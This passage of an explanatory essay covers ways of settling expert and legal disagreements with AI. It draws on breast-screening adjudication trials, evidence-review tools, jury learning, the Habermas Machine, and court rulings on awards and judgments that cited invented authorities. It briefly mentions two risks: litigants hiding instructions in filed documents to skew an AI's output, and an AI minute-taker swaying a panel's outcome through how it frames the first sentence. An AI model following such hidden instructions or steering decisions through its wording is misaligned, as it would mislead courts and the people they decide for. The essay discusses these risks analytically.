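Groups do reach decisions, of course, and they do so by giving up one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe several ways.

**Convergence.** The members can talk until their views no longer produce the conflict. If Expert 3 comes to accept that screening cuts deaths, the majority supports P, Q and R. If Expert 3 decides that false alarms outweigh the benefit, the majority rejects Q and R. An AI could help, especially if Expert 3's doubt about P comes from an old trial.

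**Authority.** The panel can let one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict and subject to appeal. An AI could have this role too. Mongin notes that the two methods of voting give the same result when there is a single judge, so neither an AI nor an official deciding alone would face the dilemma.

The panel can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. This suits a public body that has to give reasons, because its reasons will match its decision.

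Under a special majority rule, the panel can endorse only statements that nearly all its members accept. For three statements, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds is enough to rule out contradictions. On a panel of three, that means all three experts must accept a statement. None of the statements here has that support, so this panel would endorse nothing.

Giving priority to a vote on the premises can produce a decision that everyone opposes. List and Pettit illustrate this with three employees who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. One doubts that the guard would work, one doubts that the danger is serious, and one can't afford the loss. Only one employee holds each objection, so a vote on the premises would approve the sacrifice even though all three oppose it. People may also disagree about which statements are the premises. A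 doctor who is certain that healthy women of 40 should not have routine mammograms may treat that as a premise and infer that the benefit can't be worth the false alarms.

Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion both have respectable arguments in their favour, so the panel should choose between them before it votes, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours their side. It should also tell the AI that writes the minutes which rule it chose. If the AI has to guess, it may decide the outcome through what it puts in the first sentence.

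### Two readers and an adjudicator in breast screening

Mammogram reading is a good test of ways to settle expert disagreements because follow-up eventually shows, in most cases, who had cancer. Many screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram independently. In Australia, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a third, highly experienced reader decides when they disagree. Other programmes resolve disagreements through a pair of readers or a meeting.

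The second reader matters a great deal. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in Norway's programme, one of the two readers had cleared the mammogram in 23% of the cancers that screening found. The meetings that settled disagreements made mistakes too. Women cleared by a meeting were more likely to have cancer later than women cleared by both readers. The meetings discussed only suspicious cases, so this difference doesn't mean that they were careless.

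*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest randomised trial of AI in screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and sent it to one radiologist if the risk looked low or moderate, and to two if it looked high. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

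The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI group needed 44.2% less reading work.

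The software in the Swedish trial determined which mammograms would have two readers, and therefore where radiologists could disagree, but it did not settle their disagreements. The results suggest that a second opinion on every mammogram is a poor use of radiologists' time, although the trial can't separate the effect of choosing where to use two readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas.

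### When human readers overrule the AI

Warren and colleagues tested adjudication more directly. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at the two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of software made by Google, which also employed some of the researchers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then adjudicated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to review. For comparison, they did the same with the decisions of the original pairs of human readers.

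The final results were very similar, with the AI arrangement catching 49.2% of cancers and the all-human one 48.0%. Both percentages look low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. With AI, people did 46% fewer initial readings, after allowing for mammograms that the software couldn't handle, but the number of adjudications rose by 53%.

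Before adjudication, the AI seemed likely to find cancers earlier. Together, the AI and the first reader flagged 32.4% of the women who later had interval cancers, whereas two human readers flagged 15.4%. Adjudication reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the AI's advantage.

The adjudicators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had detected only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 appeared between screenings and 52 at the next round. The adjudicators also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so accepting every AI flag would have meant about 25 extra false alarms for each extra woman with cancer. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 60 times as bad as a false alarm might accept that, although for many of these women the harm from dismissal was a delayed diagnosis.

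These disagreements had several causes. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. It seems to have flagged these women for reasons unrelated to their cancer, which the adjudicators could hardly have known was there. In other cases, readers could consult earlier mammograms, which the software did not analyse, and an unchanged shadow may have reassured them. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases that went to adjudication in the AI arrangement. The software also drew boxes around suspicious areas without showing a confidence level, so readers had little basis for telling a strong warning from a weak one.

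Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that radiologists apply a stricter standard to an AI's warnings than to a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, after discussion, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI for more tests, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. These figures imply that about 1 in 100 of the AI's lone flags led to a cancer diagnosis, roughly twice the rate for a lone radiologist's. The radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI, or they may have been good at picking out its correct warnings. Follow-up of the women they did not recall should help to show which.

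*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. The readers first worked without seeing the AI's results. Both readers and a programme director then met to discuss every case that a reader or the AI had flagged. Of the 115 cancers found, the AI alone had flagged 10, and it had missed 13. To find those 10 cancers, the group discussed 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women, of whom 139 did not have cancer. Nine of the 10 were invasive cancers of a generally low-risk type, while four of the 13 that the AI missed were of an aggressive type. The group can judge whether a particular shadow looks dangerous, but the whole programme should decide whether finding mostly low-risk cancers justifies 139 false alarms.

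*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI that reviews human readers' decisions, using 2,257 past examinations that the readers had recalled. Dismissing the findings the AI scored lowest would have prevented 30.1% of the readers' false alarms, but it would also have reduced the share of cancerous areas detected from 96.7% to 91.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

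If people settle that question first, a screening service can test possible adjudicators on cases where the outcome is known. It can compare a pair of humans, an AI with access to earlier images, and a combination of the two, then use whichever does best. The screening panel can't choose an adjudicator for its value judgements this way, because no follow-up will show how many false alarms were worth accepting.

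### Disagreements in evidence reviews

Teams that review medical evidence also work in pairs. In a review of breast screening, which may start with thousands of titles and abstracts, two reviewers separately decide which studies meet the written criteria, then compare their lists and discuss the differences. A third reviewer settles any that remain. Some differences are slips, but others expose a gap in the criteria. For example, the criteria might specify trials of "women in their forties", and a trial might have enrolled women aged 39 to 49. The third reviewer then has to decide the review's scope, and the team should apply that ruling to every study it has already screened.

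An AI can act as one of the two reviewers, and it can quickly reapply a new ruling to thousands of abstracts. Using copies of the same model as both reviewers would be less sensible, because they would probably make many of the same mistakes, and the third reviewer would never see the mistakes they agreed on.

Cochrane, known for its reviews of health evidence, and three similar organisations support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). Their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) holds authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review. Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour. They must keep it under human oversight and should report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. An author who lets an AI decide whether the trial of women aged 39 to 49 counts should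 therefore tell readers, and remains accountable for the decision.

In a 2026 talk, Flemyng advised reviewers to judge an AI tool's performance in light of the potential impact of its errors and the degree of human oversight. By that standard, a tool that settles disputes unchecked should be more accurate than one whose choices a second reviewer checks. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) found that researchers often described language models as nearly ready for practical use, but it concluded that reviewers need clearer reporting and stronger safeguards before relying on them routinely.

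After the review, many guideline panels use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence and then developing recommendations. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* defines a rating as how sure the panel can be that the real effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that screening at 40 probably prevents between 0.4 and 1.6 deaths per 1,000 women. An expert who asks whether it prevents any deaths will rate the certainty as high, while one who asks whether it prevents at least 0.8 will rate it much lower. Their ratings conflict even though they agree about every trial. An adjudicator who compromised on "moderate" would answer neither question, so the panel needs to agree on the threshold first.

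The GRADE working group is developing an official tool, GRADErater, to automate ratings of certainty, and *AI-enabled GRADE* (2026) lists human oversight among its principles. Moving from evidence to a recommendation is harder to automate. Experts who had described the Core GRADE approach in a medical journal wrote for EBHC Conference that language models could streamline technical tasks but could not, "at least not yet", replace the deliberation required. "Not yet" limits this claim to current technology, whereas the argument from legitimacy would also apply to a better model.

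### Majority votes and jury learning

How developers settle disagreements also shapes AI systems. To train software that detects abusive comments, they pay people to label examples as toxic or harmless. The labellers often disagree, and developers commonly keep the label the majority chose.

Majority voting works well when a labeller makes a slip, because if one in five misreads a comment, the other four outvote them. But it works badly when a minority has a different view of what counts as abuse. Suppose 30% of labellers find a certain insult toxic, many of them because they belong to the group it targets. If a large, typical group of labellers rates each comment containing the insult, the majority will call it harmless nearly every time. Software trained on those labels learns that the insult is harmless, and its users can't see that almost a third of the labellers found it toxic.

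Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. The person running it chooses the make-up of a jury, such as one with half its members from groups that often face harassment. The system selects labellers who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also show who would have dissented and how a different jury would have decided. When Gordon and colleagues asked content moderators to choose juries, the moderators chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

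Jury learning moves the value judgement from an unnoticed voting rule to an explicit choice of jurors, which other people can criticise. Whoever picks the jury has considerable power, and the system predicts the jurors' votes on a comment they never see. A prediction based partly on someone's background may also be wrong about that person. If the health body used the method to estimate what women in their forties think about false alarms, it would still have good reason to ask some of them.

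### The Habermas Machine

An AI can look for a statement that people on different sides would accept, instead of counting votes. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to do this and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

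Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these predictions to choose the best drafts. The members then criticise the leading statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

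The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine was better than a professional. Participants' views had often moved closer together by the end of the process. Successful statements gave weight to dissenters' views while still reflecting the majority's, according to an analysis of the texts. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

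The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told *The Guardian* that some minorities might be too small to influence the statement even though the result could affect them disproportionately. She also noted that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another, which is one way mediation builds empathy. Participants mostly responded to a draft, although Habermas's ideal required people to respond to each other's reasons.

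In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud see a role for such systems in helping governments discover what a group might agree on, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes afterwards. This seems right for the screening panel too. An AI might find that both experts would sign a statement that "women at higher risk should consider earlier screening". But if one means women with a family history of breast cancer and the other means all women over 40, they still disagree, and the clinics will discover this when they decide whom to invite.

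## Can an AI decide a legal dispute?

A court has to decide who wins, whereas two experts can sign a vague statement and go on disagreeing. It can order the loser to pay or decide which school a child attends. In 2026, courts in Quebec and South Africa each considered a decision that cited nonexistent legal authorities. Both decisions carried the name of a person with the power to make them, so the courts had to ask how much of the work someone can hand to a machine before the decision is no longer theirs.

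### The arbitrator's invented authorities

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a claim by Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults. Osman signed two contracts with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman sought about C$1.2 million for the intervening period, when it said it had beds available. The health authority refused in 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or ARIHQ, the association representing such providers, had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024.

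The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. His reasoning relied on a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. None of the five existed, and the reference numbers he gave for the judgments led to unrelated cases.

ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They argued first that Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the usual three-year limit for bringing a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this. A Quebec court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar deadline for giving notice in a construction contract. Jeanniot's conclusion was therefore defensible, and a real case could have supported it.

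Their second argument was that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had delegated part of the decision to an AI. Sheehan accepted this, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision.
2. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
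3. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential, so that the award reflects their own opinion and nobody else's.
4. An arbitrator therefore may not hand the decision, or responsibility for the reasons, to anyone else, and this includes an AI.

The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard of proof applied, so AI use only had to be more likely than not. Every legal source supporting the reasoning was fictitious, so he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. Looking up the cases might have changed Jeanniot's mind, so the breach had probably affected the outcome. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

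Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, and Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. An award might be upheld if the AI's part was small or concerned a minor issue. He also left open whether a sound decision could stand on an ordinary appeal, where the higher court can examine the law for itself.

The step from invented citations to a delegated decision is the weakest part of the reasoning. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he was careless, but he decided the case himself.

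Sheehan's second premise is a partial answer. Someone who adds authorities after reaching a conclusion has never tested the conclusion against them, which would be a fault even if all five authorities had been real. But human judges can do the same when they ask a clerk to find support for a view they already hold, and nobody annuls their judgments for it.

Some of Sheehan's general remarks about AI are also doubtful. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which does not describe a language model well. He also wrote that whatever a user types into an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users, but this varies with the product and its settings. The result did not depend on either remark.

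### A judgment with 11 discrepancies

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a wealthy father had agreed at his divorce to pay for his two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the court to let him move them to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. When the father tried to appeal, the acting judge wrote a second judgment that put the order into effect in the meantime.

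The father's lawyers then found 11 discrepancies in the second judgment. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations contained sentences from other cases that the judgment did not mention. The judgment also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. A senior law librarian confirmed the list, and both sides accepted that the mother's barrister had not supplied the errors. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that the appeal court's own table has 12 entries, not 11.

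All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI because they thought the order was right regardless of any errors in the reasoning. Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote separately and called AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case. She did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. Her remarks do not bind later courts.

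Opperman then decided the question again using real authorities and reached the same result. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate.

India's Supreme Court had set a much stricter rule four weeks earlier in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quoted. Under that rule, a decision is void if "even an iota" of invented material enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the outcome. The rule is easy to apply, since nobody has to work out whether the material influenced the judge, and it gives judges a strong reason to check. But it can harm people who did nothing wrong. It would have required the appeal court to set aside an order that all three of its judges thought correct, putting the children's schooling in doubt again halfway through the year.

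Quebec weighs the seriousness of the breach, which is closer to what most countries do with arbitration. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec provision closely mirrors the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Most courts that apply the treaty require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result. Mayer Brown notes that in England a challenger would have to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently.

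### The older test for human assistants

Judges and arbitrators relied on assistants long before they had AI. *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, decided by South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal in 2002, arose from the sale of a pharmaceutical business for about 49 million rand. The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, dismissed the sellers' claims and the buyer's counterclaim. The bill sent to the sellers' attorney included an assistant's hours, and the sellers argued that the award was really the assistant's work.

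The assistant, Dario Milo, is now a partner in a law firm's AI disputes unit. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls that he wrote the first draft from Reynolds's views and under his direction, and that Reynolds then restructured it and made substantive changes. The parties had agreed to the assistant's involvement, which could include preparing a first draft. The court upheld the award and said the final question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

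This test fits AI fairly well because it concerns what the arbitrator did and doesn't require a theory of what the assistant is. An arbitrator does roughly what Reynolds did if they work out who should win, tell an AI to write that up and then revise the text, but not if they give the AI both sides' documents, ask it who should win and tidy the answer.

By his own account, Jeanniot had decided before the AI contributed anything, so he would have a reasonable case under the 2002 test. His position on consent would be weaker, because the parties in the 2002 case had agreed to the assistant, while the parties in his case had not agreed to an AI. An arbitrator also has some reason to trust a trainee's footnotes, because a trainee who invented five authorities would risk a career. That reason doesn't apply to an AI tool, and the cases it invents look like real ones.

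### How could anyone detect delegation if the citations were sound?

People discovered both sets of errors by looking up the references. An AI tool connected to a good legal database should invent fewer cases, so this clue to AI use will become rarer even if judges delegate more. If Jeanniot's tool had found five real authorities, ARIHQ would probably never have suspected anything.

Other evidence is hard to get. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges deliberate in confidence and account for their decisions in published reasons, but don't have to reveal how they drafted them. The law also presumes that judges keep their oath of office unless convincing evidence shows otherwise. A litigant who suspects that a machine decided the case therefore has to overcome this presumption without seeing the drafts, notes or prompts that might contain the evidence.

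A thorough judgment is weak evidence that a person did the thinking. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that a fair hearing includes a duty of proper consideration, so a party can challenge a judgment that ignores its main argument. But an AI can easily respond to every argument in a file, perhaps more thoroughly than a judge with forty other cases.

Few courts so far seem inclined to require judges to disclose their use of AI. Guidance for England and Wales says that judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's says that they need not disclose the use of a chatbot. Guidelines from a Council of Europe body say instead that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose such use. South Africa may adopt one, since a draft policy would reportedly require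 judicial officers to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made.

Disclosure also depends on judges knowing how an AI affected them. In the farming trial, the analysts repeated the agent's arguments for most of their choices but rarely mentioned the agent. A judge who reads an AI's summary before forming a view could sincerely report that the decision was entirely their own, even if the summary had influenced it.

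Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI. A stricter version would require judges to write a short provisional view before opening anything the AI has drafted, much as the screening panel's members could write down their numbers first. The court could keep the note sealed unless someone gave a serious reason to doubt the judgment. This would take time, and judges might resent it. They would also need to be free to change their minds, since one benefit of writing reasons is discovering that a first impression was wrong.

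### Rules for judges

On September 4, 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts issued joint guidelines on generative AI. The preamble to the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* reaffirms that judging is a fundamentally human function. The accompanying press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), presents the guidelines as recommendations, particularly for the period before the courts have their own secure tool. The table draws on The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) and Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026).

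| Task | May a Quebec judge use generative AI for it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting, rephrasing or translating text the judge has written | Yes |
| Certain administrative work | Yes |
| Finding information in sources the judge specifies | Yes |
| Summarising who said what, and in what order | Yes, if the summary interprets nothing |
| Deciding which facts are relevant or which witness to believe | No |
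| Legal reasoning, or determining the outcome | No |
| Drafting the reasons | No |

Judges must verify whatever the AI produces and remain fully responsible for it. They should not give it draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information. When in doubt, they should not use the AI.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who spoke to Canadian Lawyer, agrees that AI should not decide cases but thinks the guidelines leave judges almost nothing to do with it. According to the guidelines, almost all material connected with a judge's decisions raises confidentiality concerns. Judges also may not enter the parties' documents without appropriate verification, because a document may contain hidden instructions that skew the AI's output. The guidelines don't explain what verification would involve. Judges may use AI to correct their own text, but this is of little use if they can't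 upload a draft judgment. An approved, secure tool would remove much of this problem, but none of the four courts has one.

Shniger also considers the rule on summaries unworkable because it gives up one of AI's main strengths, finding inconsistencies. This is a fair criticism. If a witness said in March that the car was red and in June that it was blue, AI can point this out without deciding whether the witness is lying, and the judge can check both statements in the transcript. On the other hand, any summary shorter than the transcript leaves something out, so it can avoid judging relevance only in a loose sense. A better rule might let AI point to anything the judge can read in the original, but not let it assess credibility.

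Opperman found a similar distinction in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States. Courts there generally accept AI as an assistant for research, summaries, editing and drafting support if the judge verifies the output. She found no reported case in which a judge had acknowledged letting AI decide. Her best-known example of accepted use was Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law while writing a judgment and called it "jolly useful". Quebec's guidelines are stricter and forbid AI to draft any of the reasons for a judgment.

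India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh* ruling applies to judges as well as advocates but expressly does not restrict the rightful use of AI. The High Court of Kerala had gone further in 2025, barring the state's district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) are less specific, offering principles such as transparency, accountability and human oversight that courts can turn into their own rules. Johannesburg's High Court already invites acting judges to consult the guidelines, and its training programme includes a warning against relying on AI for citations.

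The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in courts as a matter of product safety. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says that systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, should count as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet certain requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, is not in this category. The recital adds that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create a duty by itself, so this sentence alone does not oblige courts to keep the final decision human. The Act's other provisions regulate the tools, and none specifies how much of a judgment a judge must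 personally think through.

### Why consent makes arbitration different

An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties, whereas a judge's comes from the state and people can't usually decline it. In *Total Support Management*, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa said that the parties agree to arbitration, choose the arbitrator or accept the selection, and define the arbitrator's powers, which they can withdraw by further agreement. The court doubted whether the constitutional right to a fair public hearing applied to private arbitration, and thought that even if it did, the parties could decide for themselves what counted as fair.

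If two companies may agree to let a retired engineer settle their dispute without a hearing or an appeal, it is hard to see why they may not choose an AI instead. The argument from legitimacy is weak here because the decision binds only those who authorised it. The argument from reciprocity, that judges should be open to being judged in the same way, also seems less pressing when the worst outcome is an unpaid invoice.

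However, the companies must know what they are agreeing to. Jeanniot's parties never had the chance to accept or refuse an AI. Their consent to arbitration was also limited, because ARIHQ had negotiated the national agreement for its members, which then had to use an arbitrator from a list of ten. A customer who accepts a bank's standard terms may have even less choice. If those terms sent every dispute to an AI that the bank had selected, the customer's signature would do little to make the process fair. The South African court likewise noted that its reasoning might not extend to arbitration imposed by statute.

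Parties can't always agree to have an AI decide their dispute. According to Mayer Brown, French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act also extends the high-risk category to AI that dispute-resolution bodies use for the same purposes as courts, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

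In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. A typical case might be a subcontractor's claim for an unpaid bill, where the contract, invoices and emails contain most of what anyone needs to know. The process works like this:

1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator.
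2. Each side submits its claims, arguments and documents.
3. The AI reviews the submissions and summarises each side's case.
4. The parties check the summaries and can point out anything it has misunderstood.
5. The AI analyses the dispute and drafts an award with reasons.
6. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award.

The fourth step improves on ordinary practice. Parties often learn that a judge has misread a document only when they read the judgment, and by then they may need an appeal to correct it. With this step, the subcontractor can point out that an email was about a different building before anyone has relied on it. The check is less useful for emphasis, because an accurate summary could still treat an email as a minor detail when the subcontractor's whole case depended on it.

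Reynolds had views and Milo wrote them up, whereas the AAA's human arbitrator starts with a complete, reasoned award and decides whether to change it. Under the 2002 test, the arbitrator would need to read enough of the file to exercise their own judgement. The parties may reasonably accept less than that for a quicker and cheaper answer, and they at least know they are doing so because the AAA tells them how the process works.

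The AAA avoids the hardest part of judging, deciding whom to believe, by restricting the service to disputes decided on documents alone. In *FJL v TGO*, no document could have shown how badly changing schools would affect a boy in his last year of primary education.

### Models and judges on the same appeal

Researchers can compare AI with real judges by giving both the same case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the conviction was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point). Of the two, only precedent should affect whether the conviction is legally sound.

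Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025) and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, with little success. They concluded that it was a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards most other considerations.

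*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on an experiment in which federal judges had decided which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges' other answers were not necessarily all mistakes. Some versions of the case used a flexible standard, and a judge who departed from the researchers' preferred answer in those versions may have been using the discretion the standard allows. Departures are harder to excuse in the versions that used a fixed rule.

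Whether these results favour AI depends partly on one's view of judging. A disliked defendant has good reason to prefer GPT-4o, because dislike should not keep anyone in prison. But experienced judges may have learned that strict rules sometimes produce cruel results, and sympathy is one way they notice when this happens. The students had no experience on the bench and decided much as the model did, which suggests that experience may explain why the judges decided differently. The results don't show whether experience makes judges wiser or only more willing to do as they please.

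The experiments tested a narrow part of a judge's job. The researchers wrote the facts, supplied the relevant law and had decided which answer was correct. In a real trial, much of the work is establishing the facts. Other researchers also found that models' moral advice is sensitive to wording, so a model that is perfectly consistent on one set of case papers may not stay consistent when two lawyers each describe the facts to suit their client.

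### Does a hearing make an AI judge seem fairer?

People are more willing to obey decisions when they consider the procedure fair, so they might disobey a court that seemed unfair even if it decided well. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of imaginary legal proceedings. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person concerned had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

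Participants generally thought the human judge was fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision both raised the AI's ratings, and in some circumstances an AI that offered both seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither. This comparison has some basis in practice, because people with small claims often get a brief decision, based only on written documents, from an official they never meet. The result does not show that people would rate an AI that offers a hearing as highly as a human who offers one.

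Chen and colleagues also looked at why people preferred a human judge. Beliefs about accuracy and about how thoroughly the judge would consider the case seemed to explain more of the gap than concerns about dignity did. If so, the gap could shrink as evidence of AI's accuracy accumulates. But the participants were rating stories, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may care more about dignity than someone reading about it.

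A hearing might make an AI court seem fairer without making it fairer. If the AI's decision never changed in response to what people said, the hearing would only calm them. A court could test this by having the AI decide the same cases with and without the litigants' oral statements and checking how often the outcome changed.

### The case for AI judges

Litigants rarely get the patient, learned judge whom critics of AI have in mind. Many wait years for a hurried one, and many more people never go to court because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases. When the appeal court decided *FJL v TGO*, the father's separate application to reduce his payments had been pending for more than 18 months. The mother said this was largely because he would not disclose his finances. An AI could have read each filing the day it arrived and identified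 what was missing, though it could not have forced him to disclose it.

An AI judge could hear huge numbers of small cases at once, at any hour and in any major language, for a few dollars each. A tenant owed a $600 deposit could get a reasoned decision the same afternoon. The tenant's realistic alternative is often no judge at all, so comparing the AI with the best human judges is irrelevant here.

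Consistency is an equally strong argument for AI judges. The spread of sentences in Partridge and Eldridge's extortion case would be hard to justify to a defendant who received the longest one. A court system could give every defendant the same AI judge, whose knowledge of the law wouldn't vary with the day or time.

A court could also test the AI on ten thousand old cases before letting it decide new ones. It could change the defendant's name, sex or accent in each case and publish how often the decision changed. A court can't test human judges this way, because they would remember the first version of the case. When the court found a fault in the AI, it could correct the fault everywhere at once and identify every past decision it had affected. Litigants could keep the right to appeal to a human judge, and judges would have more time for appeals if AI handled the routine cases.

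The barrister Zoe McCallum made a case of this kind in November 2026. According to the summary in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), she argued that AI understands the law completely, isn't affected by the time of day, invents far less than it used to and is less biased than people. The point about the time of day recalls a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, in which prisoners did much better just after the board's meal breaks. Critics have pointed out that the order of the cases was not random, so hunger may not be the reason. The evidence on sentencing disparities is much stronger.

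Downes replies that people sense countless small differences between cases, even when they can't name them. He may be right about that, but it is an awkward defence of judges in particular, because they have to give reasons so that the parties can check that nothing improper influenced them. If a judge senses a difference but can't name it, the parties can't tell whether it reflects insight or prejudice.

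A stronger objection is that one model's mistake could affect every case in the country before anyone noticed it, which is the argument from concentration applied to courts. Another is that litigants would learn to write for the machine, or hide instructions in their documents, as the Quebec guidelines warn. A third is that the state is a party to every prosecution. If a government could choose or update the model that tried its cases, it would have more influence over the outcome than it has when the case is tried by a judge it can't easily dismiss. South Africa's judiciary has resolved to keep control of its AI systems, partly to protect its independence.

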